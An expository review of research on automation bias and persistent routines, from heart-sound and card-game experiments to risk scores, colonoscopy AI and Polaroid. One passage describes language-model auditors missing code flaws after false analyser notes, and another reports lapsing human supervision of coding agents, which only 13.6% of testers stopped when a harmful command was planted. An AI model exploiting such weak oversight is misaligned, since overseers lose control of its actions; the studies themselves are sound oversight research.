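The closest experimental test of whether people notice when their assumption about a system's reliability no longer holds used a conventional decision aid rather than a language model. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI classifier. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

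The researchers told participants that the classifier had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Participants then judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the classifier's advice so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

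Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, but their average trust in the classifier fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 12.5% said unprompted that the classifier had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked whether anything about it had changed.

Frequent disagreement with the classifier could have warned the doctors that its advice was getting worse. As a rough estimate, if a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly without help, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the two will disagree on about 2.6 recordings out of ten in the first block, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the last. The early rise is easy to attribute to chance, but disagreement on eight recordings out of ten is much harder to explain that way. A doctor who realised that the advice in the last block was always wrong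 could have got every answer in that block right by reversing it.

Half the participants had to enter their own answer before they saw the classifier's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. These participants' initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the recordings had not become harder. After seeing the advice, however, they gave up many of their correct answers. In the last block, any change towards the advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which is a clear case of what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

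Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered before seeing the advice were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start. Individual scores varied so widely that this gap between two groups of 24 could be due to chance, so there is only weak evidence that forcing reduced accuracy. Trials with other tasks and designs give a fuller picture of how well forcing works as a remedy.

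Participants who answered first also became less confident in their first answers, though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the classifier. This would explain why forming their own view protected participants so little.

A general warning to trust the classifier less would not have solved the problem, because the right amount of trust changed within 40 recordings and nobody told participants when. In the first block, participants scored 81% with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice. From the second block on, they did better than the classifier but worse than people working without it.

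Real systems seldom fail so fast or so completely. Hospital staff may also trust a system because of months of good results, whereas these participants had one published figure and ten recordings. Longer experience might make a decline harder to accept or easier to recognise. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in accuracy, though the steady quality of the first answers suggests that its effect was small.

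### Language models that trust their tools

An organisation might hand the checking to another AI system, but language models can also rely too heavily on their aids. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models from four companies in 16,572 audits of computer code for security flaws. The models also received notes like those from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models detected was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, often because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. When one model verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed, its accuracy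 with false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance. Models can also defer to a supposed colleague. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), models judged whether an agent had completed its task after reading a remark from a reviewer who admitted only skimming the work but thought it might be incomplete. Depending on the model, 7% to 14% of verdicts that had been correct without the remark became wrong.

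## Laboratory experiments on the persistence of routines

In a laboratory, researchers can teach people a procedure, change the conditions at a chosen moment, and compare their performance with that of people trained differently or not at all. This is harder in a real organisation, where it is often unclear when a routine became outdated or how well people would have performed if they had never learned it. Researchers have run these experiments with individuals, with groups whose members they replaced one at a time, and with pairs who had to build a routine together.

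### A rule that becomes a habit

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1942. He asked people to measure out a given amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. If the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, people could get 100 units by filling B, then filling A once and C twice from it, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100 in B. The same rule, B − A − 2C, solved several problems in a row.

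Luchins then changed the problems without telling the participants. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20, the rule still works, but so does the simpler A − C. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the rule gives 42, and only A − C works.

According to the figures usually quoted from Luchins's work, 83% of the trained people used the long method on problems where both methods worked, and 64% failed the problem where only the short method worked. Among people who had not done the training problems, fewer than 1% used the long method and about 5% failed the problem that needed the short one.

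Using the long rule where both methods work is hardly a mistake, because it gives the right answer and looking for a shortcut also takes time. The failures on the last problem are harder to defend. The rule plainly gave the wrong amount, and nearly everyone without training found the alternative, so practice had made the problem harder.

Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022), in *Target-the-Two*, propose that attention helps explain why routines persist. Once people have found a strategy, its main elements come to mind automatically when they see a similar problem, so applying it is easier than searching for another. On this account, a person can keep using an outdated method without believing it is the best one or having any interest in preserving it.

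### Judgements passed on to newcomers

Luchins's participants had learned the rule themselves, whereas Morison's gun crew, who stood at attention for horses that were no longer there, had presumably learned their drill from others. In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group could keep an arbitrary practice after everyone who started it had left.

Jacobs and Campbell used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judged the distance on their own typically said about 4 inches. The researchers put participants in groups with confederates, people secretly working for the researchers, who said about 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, until no confederates remained.

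The participants also gave high estimates, and newcomers picked these up from them. Traces of this arbitrary tradition lasted for four or five generations of members after the last confederate had left. The estimates then returned to what people say when alone, although nobody had shown that the high ones were wrong.

Slightly imperfect copying is enough to produce such a decline. Suppose the founders' estimate is 12 inches too high, and each newcomer keeps 60% of the excess passed on to them. After five newcomers, the excess is below 1 inch. If each keeps 95%, it is still more than 9 inches. How long an arbitrary practice lasts therefore depends heavily on how faithfully newcomers copy it.

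The sociologist Lynne Zucker showed in 1977 that how people understand their situation can affect this persistence. She used the same illusion but described the task differently to different participants. Some thought they were working with another person, others thought they were taking part in an organisation, and others were also led to believe that their partner held an office in it. The inflated estimates shrank least from person to person when participants thought their partner held an office, and most when they saw the partner as just another individual. Participants in the office version also resisted most when someone later tried to change their estimates.

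Zucker's result supports the idea that people preserve a practice partly because they consider it the proper way to do a job. However, neither experiment shows that people would keep a practice despite clear evidence against it. The participants could not measure the light's movement, so it was reasonable to rely on a more experienced person, and copying a bad estimate had no consequences for them.

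### A card game for studying routines

A routine usually involves several people doing different things, rather than all making the same judgement. Cohen and Bacdayan built this into Target the Two, the card game they designed for the experiment reported in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994).

Two players use the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each holds one card. One of the other four lies on a target space, one face up beside it, and two face down. The players take turns exchanging their card for one on the table, or passing, until the two of hearts is on the target. The colour-keeper may exchange with the target only if both cards have the same colour, and the number-keeper only if both have the same number. Neither player can see the other's card, and they may not talk.

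Suppose the colour-keeper holds the two of hearts, the number-keeper holds the four of clubs, the two of clubs lies face up, and the three of clubs is on the target. The pair can finish in four moves.

| Player | Move | Card on the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-keeper | Exchanges the two of hearts for the face-up two of clubs | Three of clubs |
| Number-keeper | Exchanges the four of clubs for the face-up two of hearts | Three of clubs |
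| Colour-keeper | Places the two of clubs on the target (same colour) | Two of clubs |
| Number-keeper | Places the two of hearts on the target (same number) | Two of hearts |

On the black route, the two of clubs reaches the target before the two of hearts. On the red route, the number-keeper replaces the three or four of clubs on the target with the heart of the same number, and the colour-keeper then places the two of hearts. Which route is shorter depends on the deal. Each route gives the final move to a different player, so the players must choose the same one. A player who switches routes alone gets in the partner's way.

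Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs of players developed interlocking sequences of moves with the main characteristics of organisational routines. They also found evidence that each player stored part of the routine as procedural memory, the largely automatic memory for how to do things. Such routines make people fast and reliable, but people may also carry them over to situations the routines don't fit.

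Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who all played the same 40 deals. On the deal in the example, five pairs found the four-move solution, and most of the others took five to nine moves. Most pairs did not stick to one route, but a small minority stuck rigidly to one and made more errors.

Egidi's counts show how flexible the pairs were. All 32 took the black route on one deal, and 30 took the red route on another. At most two pairs can therefore have used the same route on all 27 deals for which he gives figures. The pairs also improved with practice. On three deals, the colour-keeper held the card that the partner needed for the red route, and the two of hearts lay face up. The number taking the red route on these deals rose from 19 to 22 and then 28.

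Egidi concluded that players remember a few simple rules rather than whole sequences of moves. One such rule is that a colour-keeper who holds the two of clubs should put it on the target. The same rule can lead to different sequences on different deals, so an observer who recorded only the sequences might think the players were varying their routine when they were following the same rule.

### Training that suits the wrong deals

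The pairs in Egidi's experiment played a mixture of deals from the start, so they had little reason to settle on one route. In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* (1997), Egidi and Narduzzo trained one group of pairs on deals that were easier to solve by one route, and another group on deals that favoured the alternative. Both groups then played the same further deals.

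Each group kept using the route it had trained on more often than the other group did. Some pairs in both groups used their trained route every time, even on deals where it was inefficient. Both groups faced the same later deals, so their training probably explains the difference. This is good evidence of small-scale path dependence, but it does not show whether players found it hard to think of the other route or expected their partners to stay with the familiar one.

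Attanasi and colleagues had 480 people at a folk festival in southern Italy play a version of the game in which one person made both players' moves. The first 16 deals favoured one route. The next 16 were random, so each route was better for about half of them. The researchers called players "routinized" if they used the trained route on at least 75% of the random deals they completed.

Among players who reached the random deals, 19% of those trained on the black route and 35% of those trained on the red route met this standard. A player choosing routes by coin toss would meet it over 16 deals only about 4% of the time. Many people therefore favoured one route even without a partner to coordinate with.

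The training may not explain all of this, because some players may have found one route more natural from the start. A fairer test would compare how often people used the red route after training on it and after training on the black one, as Egidi and Narduzzo did with pairs. Most players had also learned the trained route poorly. Only about 10% used it on at least three-quarters of the training deals, so some of the later persistence came from people who had only just learned one method.

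Keeping to one route also had advantages. Among the players who had learned it well, those who stuck to it took 28 seconds per deal, compared with 37 for those who varied their approach. They needed slightly more moves per deal (6.2 against 5.9), but that difference could be due to chance. Among less skilled players who finished all 32 deals, those who stuck to one route needed 7.1 moves per deal and the others 6.6, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

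Whether these players should have changed their method depends on the scoring. The researchers gave €50 to the best of every 20 players, ranked by deals completed, then number of moves, then time. More than half usually completed every deal, so the number of moves decided the winner, and a familiar but longer route was a handicap. If time had ranked second, the same habit could have been an advantage. Attanasi and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment by Garapin and Hollard, who found that players kept more to routines when their pay depended on time than when it depended on moves.

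### Whether reflection helps people adapt

If habits come to mind automatically, stopping to think might help people drop them. Alves, Vastola and colleagues (2023), in *When Reflection Hurts*, tested this with 160 MBA students who had led a group at work. The students formed 80 pairs and played up to 40 deals of Target the Two. The researchers then announced, without warning, that the pairs would play another 40 with the two of clubs as the goal and the players' roles reversed.

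Just before this second round, half the pairs wrote briefly about a time when intuition had served them well or careful thought had served them badly, and the other half wrote about the opposite. Half of each group also saw on the screen how far they were from the smallest possible number of moves. Pairs earned money for each completed deal, minus a charge for each move.

| Average earnings per pair in the second round | Wrote in favour of intuition | Wrote in favour of reflection |
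|---|---|---|
| Without the distance on the screen | $28.11 | $25.68 |
| With the distance on the screen | $28.60 | $27.96 |

The pairs encouraged to use intuition earned more, although both groups had earned about $23.50 in the first round. The difference was clear only among pairs who did not see their distance from the best solution. For the others, Alves and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive.

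Performance fell by a similar amount in both groups immediately after the change, but the intuitive pairs then improved faster. They averaged 7.8 moves on the first five deals of the round, compared with 7.1 for the reflective pairs. When the same deals came up again later, the intuitive pairs averaged 5.0 moves and the reflective pairs 6.1. The intuitive pairs also settled on a smaller set of patterns, while the reflective pairs kept trying alternatives.

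These results suggest that intuition helped mainly by letting people build a new routine quickly. There is less evidence that it helped them abandon the old one. People tend to overuse one familiar sequence in this game, and the intuitive pairs used it an average of 12.6 times in a round, compared with 13.4 for the reflective pairs.

The title goes further than the experiment supports, because every pair wrote in favour of either intuition or reflection. Without a neutral group for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether reflection made people worse or intuition made them better. The brief writing task also had a surprisingly large effect, accounting for 41% of the variance in performance by the researchers' measure. A pilot with 96 graduate students gave similar results, which makes a fluke less likely, but a replication by another team would be valuable.

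Alves and colleagues contrast their finding with an earlier study by Wollersheim and Heimeriks, who attributed better moves in the same game to greater deliberation. Wollersheim and Heimeriks sorted pairs by how well they had adapted to a change, so the successful pairs might have differed in other ways. Alves and colleagues assigned the writing tasks at random, which better supports a causal claim.

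However, the players reflected privately, since they could not talk to each other. A manager who wants staff to think about a procedure would more likely call a meeting, where one person might point out what another had missed. Without talking, the players had to work out each other's intentions from their moves, which is harder when people constantly experiment. Reflection might be more useful to people who can agree on a new plan before trying it.

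The effect of the screen display may be more useful to an organisation than the advice to trust intuition. Showing reflective pairs how far they were from the best solution raised their earnings by $2.28, nearly as much as the $2.43 advantage that intuition gave pairs without the display. Alves and colleagues treat the missing display as a model of an ambiguous business environment. Zollo, Alves and colleagues (2020) presented the same experiment in *Intuitive learning and the evolution of dynamic capabilities* and called the missing display low "information availability", which is closer to what the players experienced. Few firms can know how far their current practice is from the best possible one.

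It is also unclear how much the old routine hurt the players' performance. Both groups earned more in the second round than in the first, so their experience may have helped more than it hurt. The new game only exchanged hearts and clubs, so the general strategy still worked, but each player had to learn the partner's role. To measure any harm, the researchers would have needed to compare these pairs with pairs who had never played the original version.

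### What the games leave out

Partners in Target the Two shared the same goal and rewards, so neither stood to lose influence by changing their method. No player's career depended on the red route, either. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out hierarchy and politics, so it cannot test the theory of routines as truces.

Switching routes was also very easy for the players, who needed no retraining budget, new equipment or permission from a regulator. A hospital that replaces a form, by contrast, may need new software, revised contracts and a period in which staff use both systems. These requirements could keep a practice in place for years, even if people would give it up after ten deals of cards in the laboratory.

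The laboratory games also leave out things that make change easier at work. Colleagues can discuss a problem, customers can complain, and managers can copy a competitor or order everyone to switch at once. Because the games exclude both these aids and the obstacles to change, the share of rigid players in an experiment is a poor guide to how many organisations keep outdated routines.

The experiments also differ in whether people had to notice the change for themselves. Luchins did not announce that his rule had stopped working, and Egidi and Narduzzo gave no signal when the deals began to favour another route. The pairs in *When Reflection Hurts*, however, heard the new rules before they played. They had to learn a replacement for a routine they already knew was obsolete, whereas people in an organisation often have to discover that a routine is obsolete.

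## Field data on people working with automated systems

Researchers have studied call screeners, judges, doctors and programmers using automated systems at work, where the systems' errors are real rather than planted and people have colleagues, caseloads and careers to consider. They have found some deference to the systems, but also people who overrule them, follow them selectively or stop using them.

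### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call screeners decide which reports to send for investigation. Starting in August 2016, the screeners saw a risk score of 1 to 20 for most reports. A statistical model calculated the score from county records on the people involved, including their past contact with welfare services and the courts. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the software marked an investigation as mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

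The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real figures. As a result, screeners had seen wrong scores for some families, though most scores were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw up to December 2017 with the ones they should have seen.

The screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after they got it, but chose different reports. Among reports that met the model's threshold for mandatory investigation, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

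However, the screeners did not follow the tool blindly. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% when it was right or too high. They sent 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. The investigations suggest that the screeners were right to doubt the low scores. In the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others.

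The screeners may not have realised that any score was wrong. The zeros hid parts of a family's history that the screeners could still see in the county's records, so they may have judged the family by those records and the call. Whether or not they noticed the errors, they gave weight to evidence that contradicted the score, which people with automation bias fail to do.

The 57% figure could still include some over-reliance, but many of those families may have been just below the threshold, and overruling the software meant going to a supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reconstruct which reports the fault would have affected before the tool arrived, so they could not tell how often screeners would have investigated such families unaided. Below the top range, screeners treated scores that were too high much like correct ones. They may have been deferring to the tool, or they may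 have feared leaving a child in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could look at the original records and had learned the job without a score. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

### Judges with risk scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that scores predicting reoffending influenced Virginia judges when they sentenced people for serious crimes. According to an earlier abstract of the work, in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. The judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to reduce prison numbers, but the scores led to no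 net fall in incarceration and no detectable gain in public safety.

Judges departed systematically from the algorithm's recommendations, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they had other aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge might give a young defendant a short sentence despite a high score because young people seem less blameworthy. The judge may fully believe the prediction, so this would not be algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about call screeners, who can trust a score and still decide that something else matters more.

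Selective departures from recommendations can also be unfair. Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that the racial gap in detention widened after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. An average rate of agreement would not show either pattern.

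### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

Doctors who come to rely on a system may perform worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting bowel growths. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided.

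The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the software, this rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

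This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the fall in detection. The later patients were younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the procedure, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

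Workload also changed. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting those done both with and without AI, even though it excluded the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly whether or not they had become used to AI.

It is also unclear what the doctors lost, if anything. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience and seem unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit they could perhaps reverse more quickly than they could regain lost skill. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors probably missed mostly less serious growths.

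A real decline would affect how researchers interpret trials of the software. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before the software is introduced. Afterwards, they detect them in 30% of patients when they use it and 23% when they do not. A trial comparing the two later groups would show a gain of 7 points, but the detection rate with the software is only 2 points higher than it was before, and the rate without it is 5 points lower.

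Other evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, whose literature search ran until August 2026, found no other direct study of unaided performance after exposure to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, reports a "reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. But doctors could improve when using the software and still get worse at working without it, so a test of skill loss has to measure unaided procedures.

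### Programmers who stop approving each step

Coding agents leave detailed records of how people supervise them. Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 gave it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is the agent's work between user messages).

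Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every step and instead watching for problems. That is plausible, because someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt. But interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

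The figures also compare different groups of people. They cover accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to give the agent more freedom from the start.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. Their position paper draws on earlier research and presents no new data on how people use agents.

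Later figures from Anthropic give some support to the idea of approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They evidently considered plans more carefully, or had more preferences about them. The 97% figure alone does not show that people were careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of requests if only one in 200 deserved refusal.

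Anthropic had to plant a harmful command in a test to find out whether people would stop it, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers did. In August 2026 the company began replacing most requests for human approval with automated checks by default. Its usage data therefore describe an arrangement that many users no longer have, and its interpretation of the data supports a change it wanted to make to its own product.

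### Breast screening that improved with AI

Deferring to an automated system does not always make results worse. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

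| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it reduced the number of readings by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, describes smaller gains elsewhere. In a Korean study, detection was 13.8% higher with AI, and a study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI found 4% more cancers, a difference that could be due to chance.

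The Swedish result is compatible with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because an AI that is rarely wrong can help radiologists overall even if they follow some of its errors. The Swedish trial compared whole screening arrangements, so it cannot show how many cancers the radiologists missed because the AI had not marked them.

Higher sensitivity also does not prove that every extra cancer was worth finding. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, and that drop could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

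### An AI stethoscope that few doctors used

The main problem in the British TRICORDER trial was that doctors hardly used the system. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive a stethoscope that analyses heart sounds and electrical signals, and 109 to continue as usual. After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure; their rate was 0.94 times that of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

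The 972 clinicians who used the AI stethoscope examined 12,725 patients with it, about 13 each on average. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes Kelshiker as saying that in some practices it added steps and did not work well with electronic records.

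A conventional device with the same drawbacks might also have gone unused, so these doctors were not necessarily averse to algorithms. It is also unclear whether they were wrong to stop using the stethoscope. Two-thirds of the people it flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. That may be acceptable for a quick first test, but a busy practice has to arrange the extra blood tests and scans.

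Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as apparently similar patients in practices that did not receive it. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains that this comparison loses the protection of random assignment, because the stethoscopes were assigned to practices at random but doctors decided which patients to examine with them. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on the article, noted that those patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. They may therefore have been more likely to have heart failure already, and statistical matching may not remove all of that difference.

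### Why field data seldom separate bias from justified trust

Most organisations can easily count how often staff accept a system's recommendations, but this figure is a poor measure of their judgement. Suppose software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two reviewers each accept 90 of its recommendations. The first accepts exactly the 90 that are right, while the second pays no attention and rejects ten at random, which on average means accepting nine wrong recommendations and rejecting nine right ones. Their acceptance counts are the same, so an organisation can't tell them apart without knowing the correct answers.

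In the workplace, the correct answer often stays unknown or depends on the decision itself. If a call screener closes a report, no social worker visits the family, and people may never find out that a child was in danger. If a judge sends someone to prison, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed another crime if free. Researchers who use only cases with known outcomes therefore study a group that the decision-makers selected.

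Even frequent errors can go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they could not easily work out these rates. A doctor who trusted the system when it gave no alert might have been biased, or might have had no accessible evidence that it was unreliable.

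People also choose when to use a system. Doctors may turn to an aid for patients who already worry them, and programmers may let an agent run unsupervised on tasks they consider safe. Comparing cases with and without the system therefore can't separate its effect from the reasons people had for using it. Random assignment solves this problem, but a trial that measures only final results, as the Swedish one did, cannot show whether people followed the system for good reasons.

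A hospital could learn more by hiding a system's advice in a random sample of cases, recording what staff decided, and following up every patient. This would show what staff do unaided and how often the advice changes a right decision into a wrong one. Deliberately showing people wrong advice would test this more directly, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a trial would be unethical in child welfare. Researchers in that field therefore depend on accidental faults that organisations are willing to disclose.

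## Field studies of organisations after conditions changed

An organisation can keep an outdated routine for years, so researchers need longer records than an experiment provides. Some have written detailed histories of companies that failed to adapt, and others have compared many organisations statistically. The most exact measurements come from medicine, where researchers can use a trial to date when the evidence turned against a treatment.

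### Polaroid and the profits from film

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, developed digital technology early but kept a business model based on selling film. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) used its history in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* to argue that managers' beliefs can hold a company back as much as its skills can.

Polaroid expected the change to electronic imaging. It set up an electronic imaging unit in 1981, according to Buse's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*. A report the company commissioned in 1984 predicted that amateurs would view their pictures on a television and print them only if they wanted to. By 1989, digital imaging took up more than 40% of Polaroid's research spending, according to Davies's lecture slides, *Polaroid*.

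Gavetti writes in *The Business Case For An Open Mind* (Tuck School of Business) that Polaroid's digital group had a working prototype of a consumer camera by 1993, arguably the first with a megapixel sensor. But Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and made its money on film, which digital cameras don't use. Senior managers moved the group to a digital X-ray machine, which failed. Polaroid released its first consumer digital camera in 1996, when more than forty other firms were already selling one. In 1997, over 90% of its revenue still came from established products. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2001.

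Some made-up figures illustrate why the managers might have hesitated. Suppose Polaroid lost $5 on each film camera and then made $6 on each of 30 packs of film, for a total profit of $175 per customer. If a digital camera made $40 and nothing afterwards, selling one to a customer who would otherwise have bought film would cost the company $135. But some customers would leave for a rival's digital camera anyway. If a customer would do so with probability q, the expected profit from staying with film is $175 × (1 − q), and the digital camera is the better choice once q exceeds about 77%. Staying with film could therefore have been sensible until quite late, at least for existing customers.

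The argument for inertia is that the managers in Tripsas and Gavetti's study may never have considered whether demand for film would last. Davies quotes one of them as saying that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning the film. This later stopped being true, but a manager who treated it as a permanent fact would have had no reason to ask how many customers would still want film in five years.

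Polaroid also had reasons unrelated to film profits for delaying its digital camera. Buse finds evidence that its laboratory staff were never satisfied with the resolution of their digital prototypes, a sensitive matter for a company whose film had a reputation for poor quality. The camera Polaroid eventually released cost about $3,000 to $5,000, and a version launched in 1993 would probably have been too expensive for most instant-camera buyers.

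### Newspapers that spent money but kept their habits

A company's spending and habits can diverge. Polaroid's research budget, for example, would have made it look like it was adapting. Clark Gilbert explained this divergence in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how eight American newspapers responded to the internet. As ESCP Business School's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises his distinction, resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organisation invests in, and routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those resources.

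Gilbert found that a sense of threat made newspapers more willing to invest in the web but also made their routines more rigid. Once managers feared that websites would take their advertising, they funded online editions they had previously neglected. But they also tightened central control, experimented less and fell back on what they knew, so many sites largely reproduced the printed paper. Newspapers developed new services more successfully when they brought in outsiders early and ran the website as a separate unit, whose staff could treat the web as an opportunity.

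If Gilbert is right, stronger warnings about a change may lead managers to spend more on the wrong thing. However, the evidence is a close reading of eight cases, and the newspapers themselves chose whether to separate their websites. Those that did may already have had managers who were more willing to experiment.

### Whether a better option was visible at the time

People who write about a bankrupt company already know the outcome. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that Kodak's failure to move from film to digital has become a standard example of inertia, and that these accounts portray the company as having underestimated the likelihood of technological change. Yet a Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, and Imperial College London calls it too simplistic to claim that Kodak and Polaroid failed to appreciate what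 digital technology would do. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that firms facing a threatening technology look rational, active and innovative when judged by the conditions beforehand.

Choosing cases because they failed can also make inertia look like a cause of failure when it isn't. Suppose 100 firms face a new technology, and 40 keep their old product while 60 switch. If a quarter of each group fails, keeping the old product made no difference. But a researcher who studies only the ten failed firms that kept it will find inertia in every case, and will miss the 30 that kept it and survived and the 15 that switched and failed.

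*Strategic inertia and renewal* (Perini, Carneiro and Miller, 2024) compares two large rival consumer goods companies in Brazil, called Alpha and Beta, that faced the same conditions. Both relied on direct selling, in which self-employed sellers take a catalogue to their customers. From the early 2000s, economic growth gave many sellers the chance of a formal job with a steadier income, and smartphones later let customers compare prices and buy without a catalogue. In 2010, Beta hired consultants to forecast the industry twenty years ahead, and the next year it began to add other sales channels. Alpha did not adapt promptly or sufficiently.

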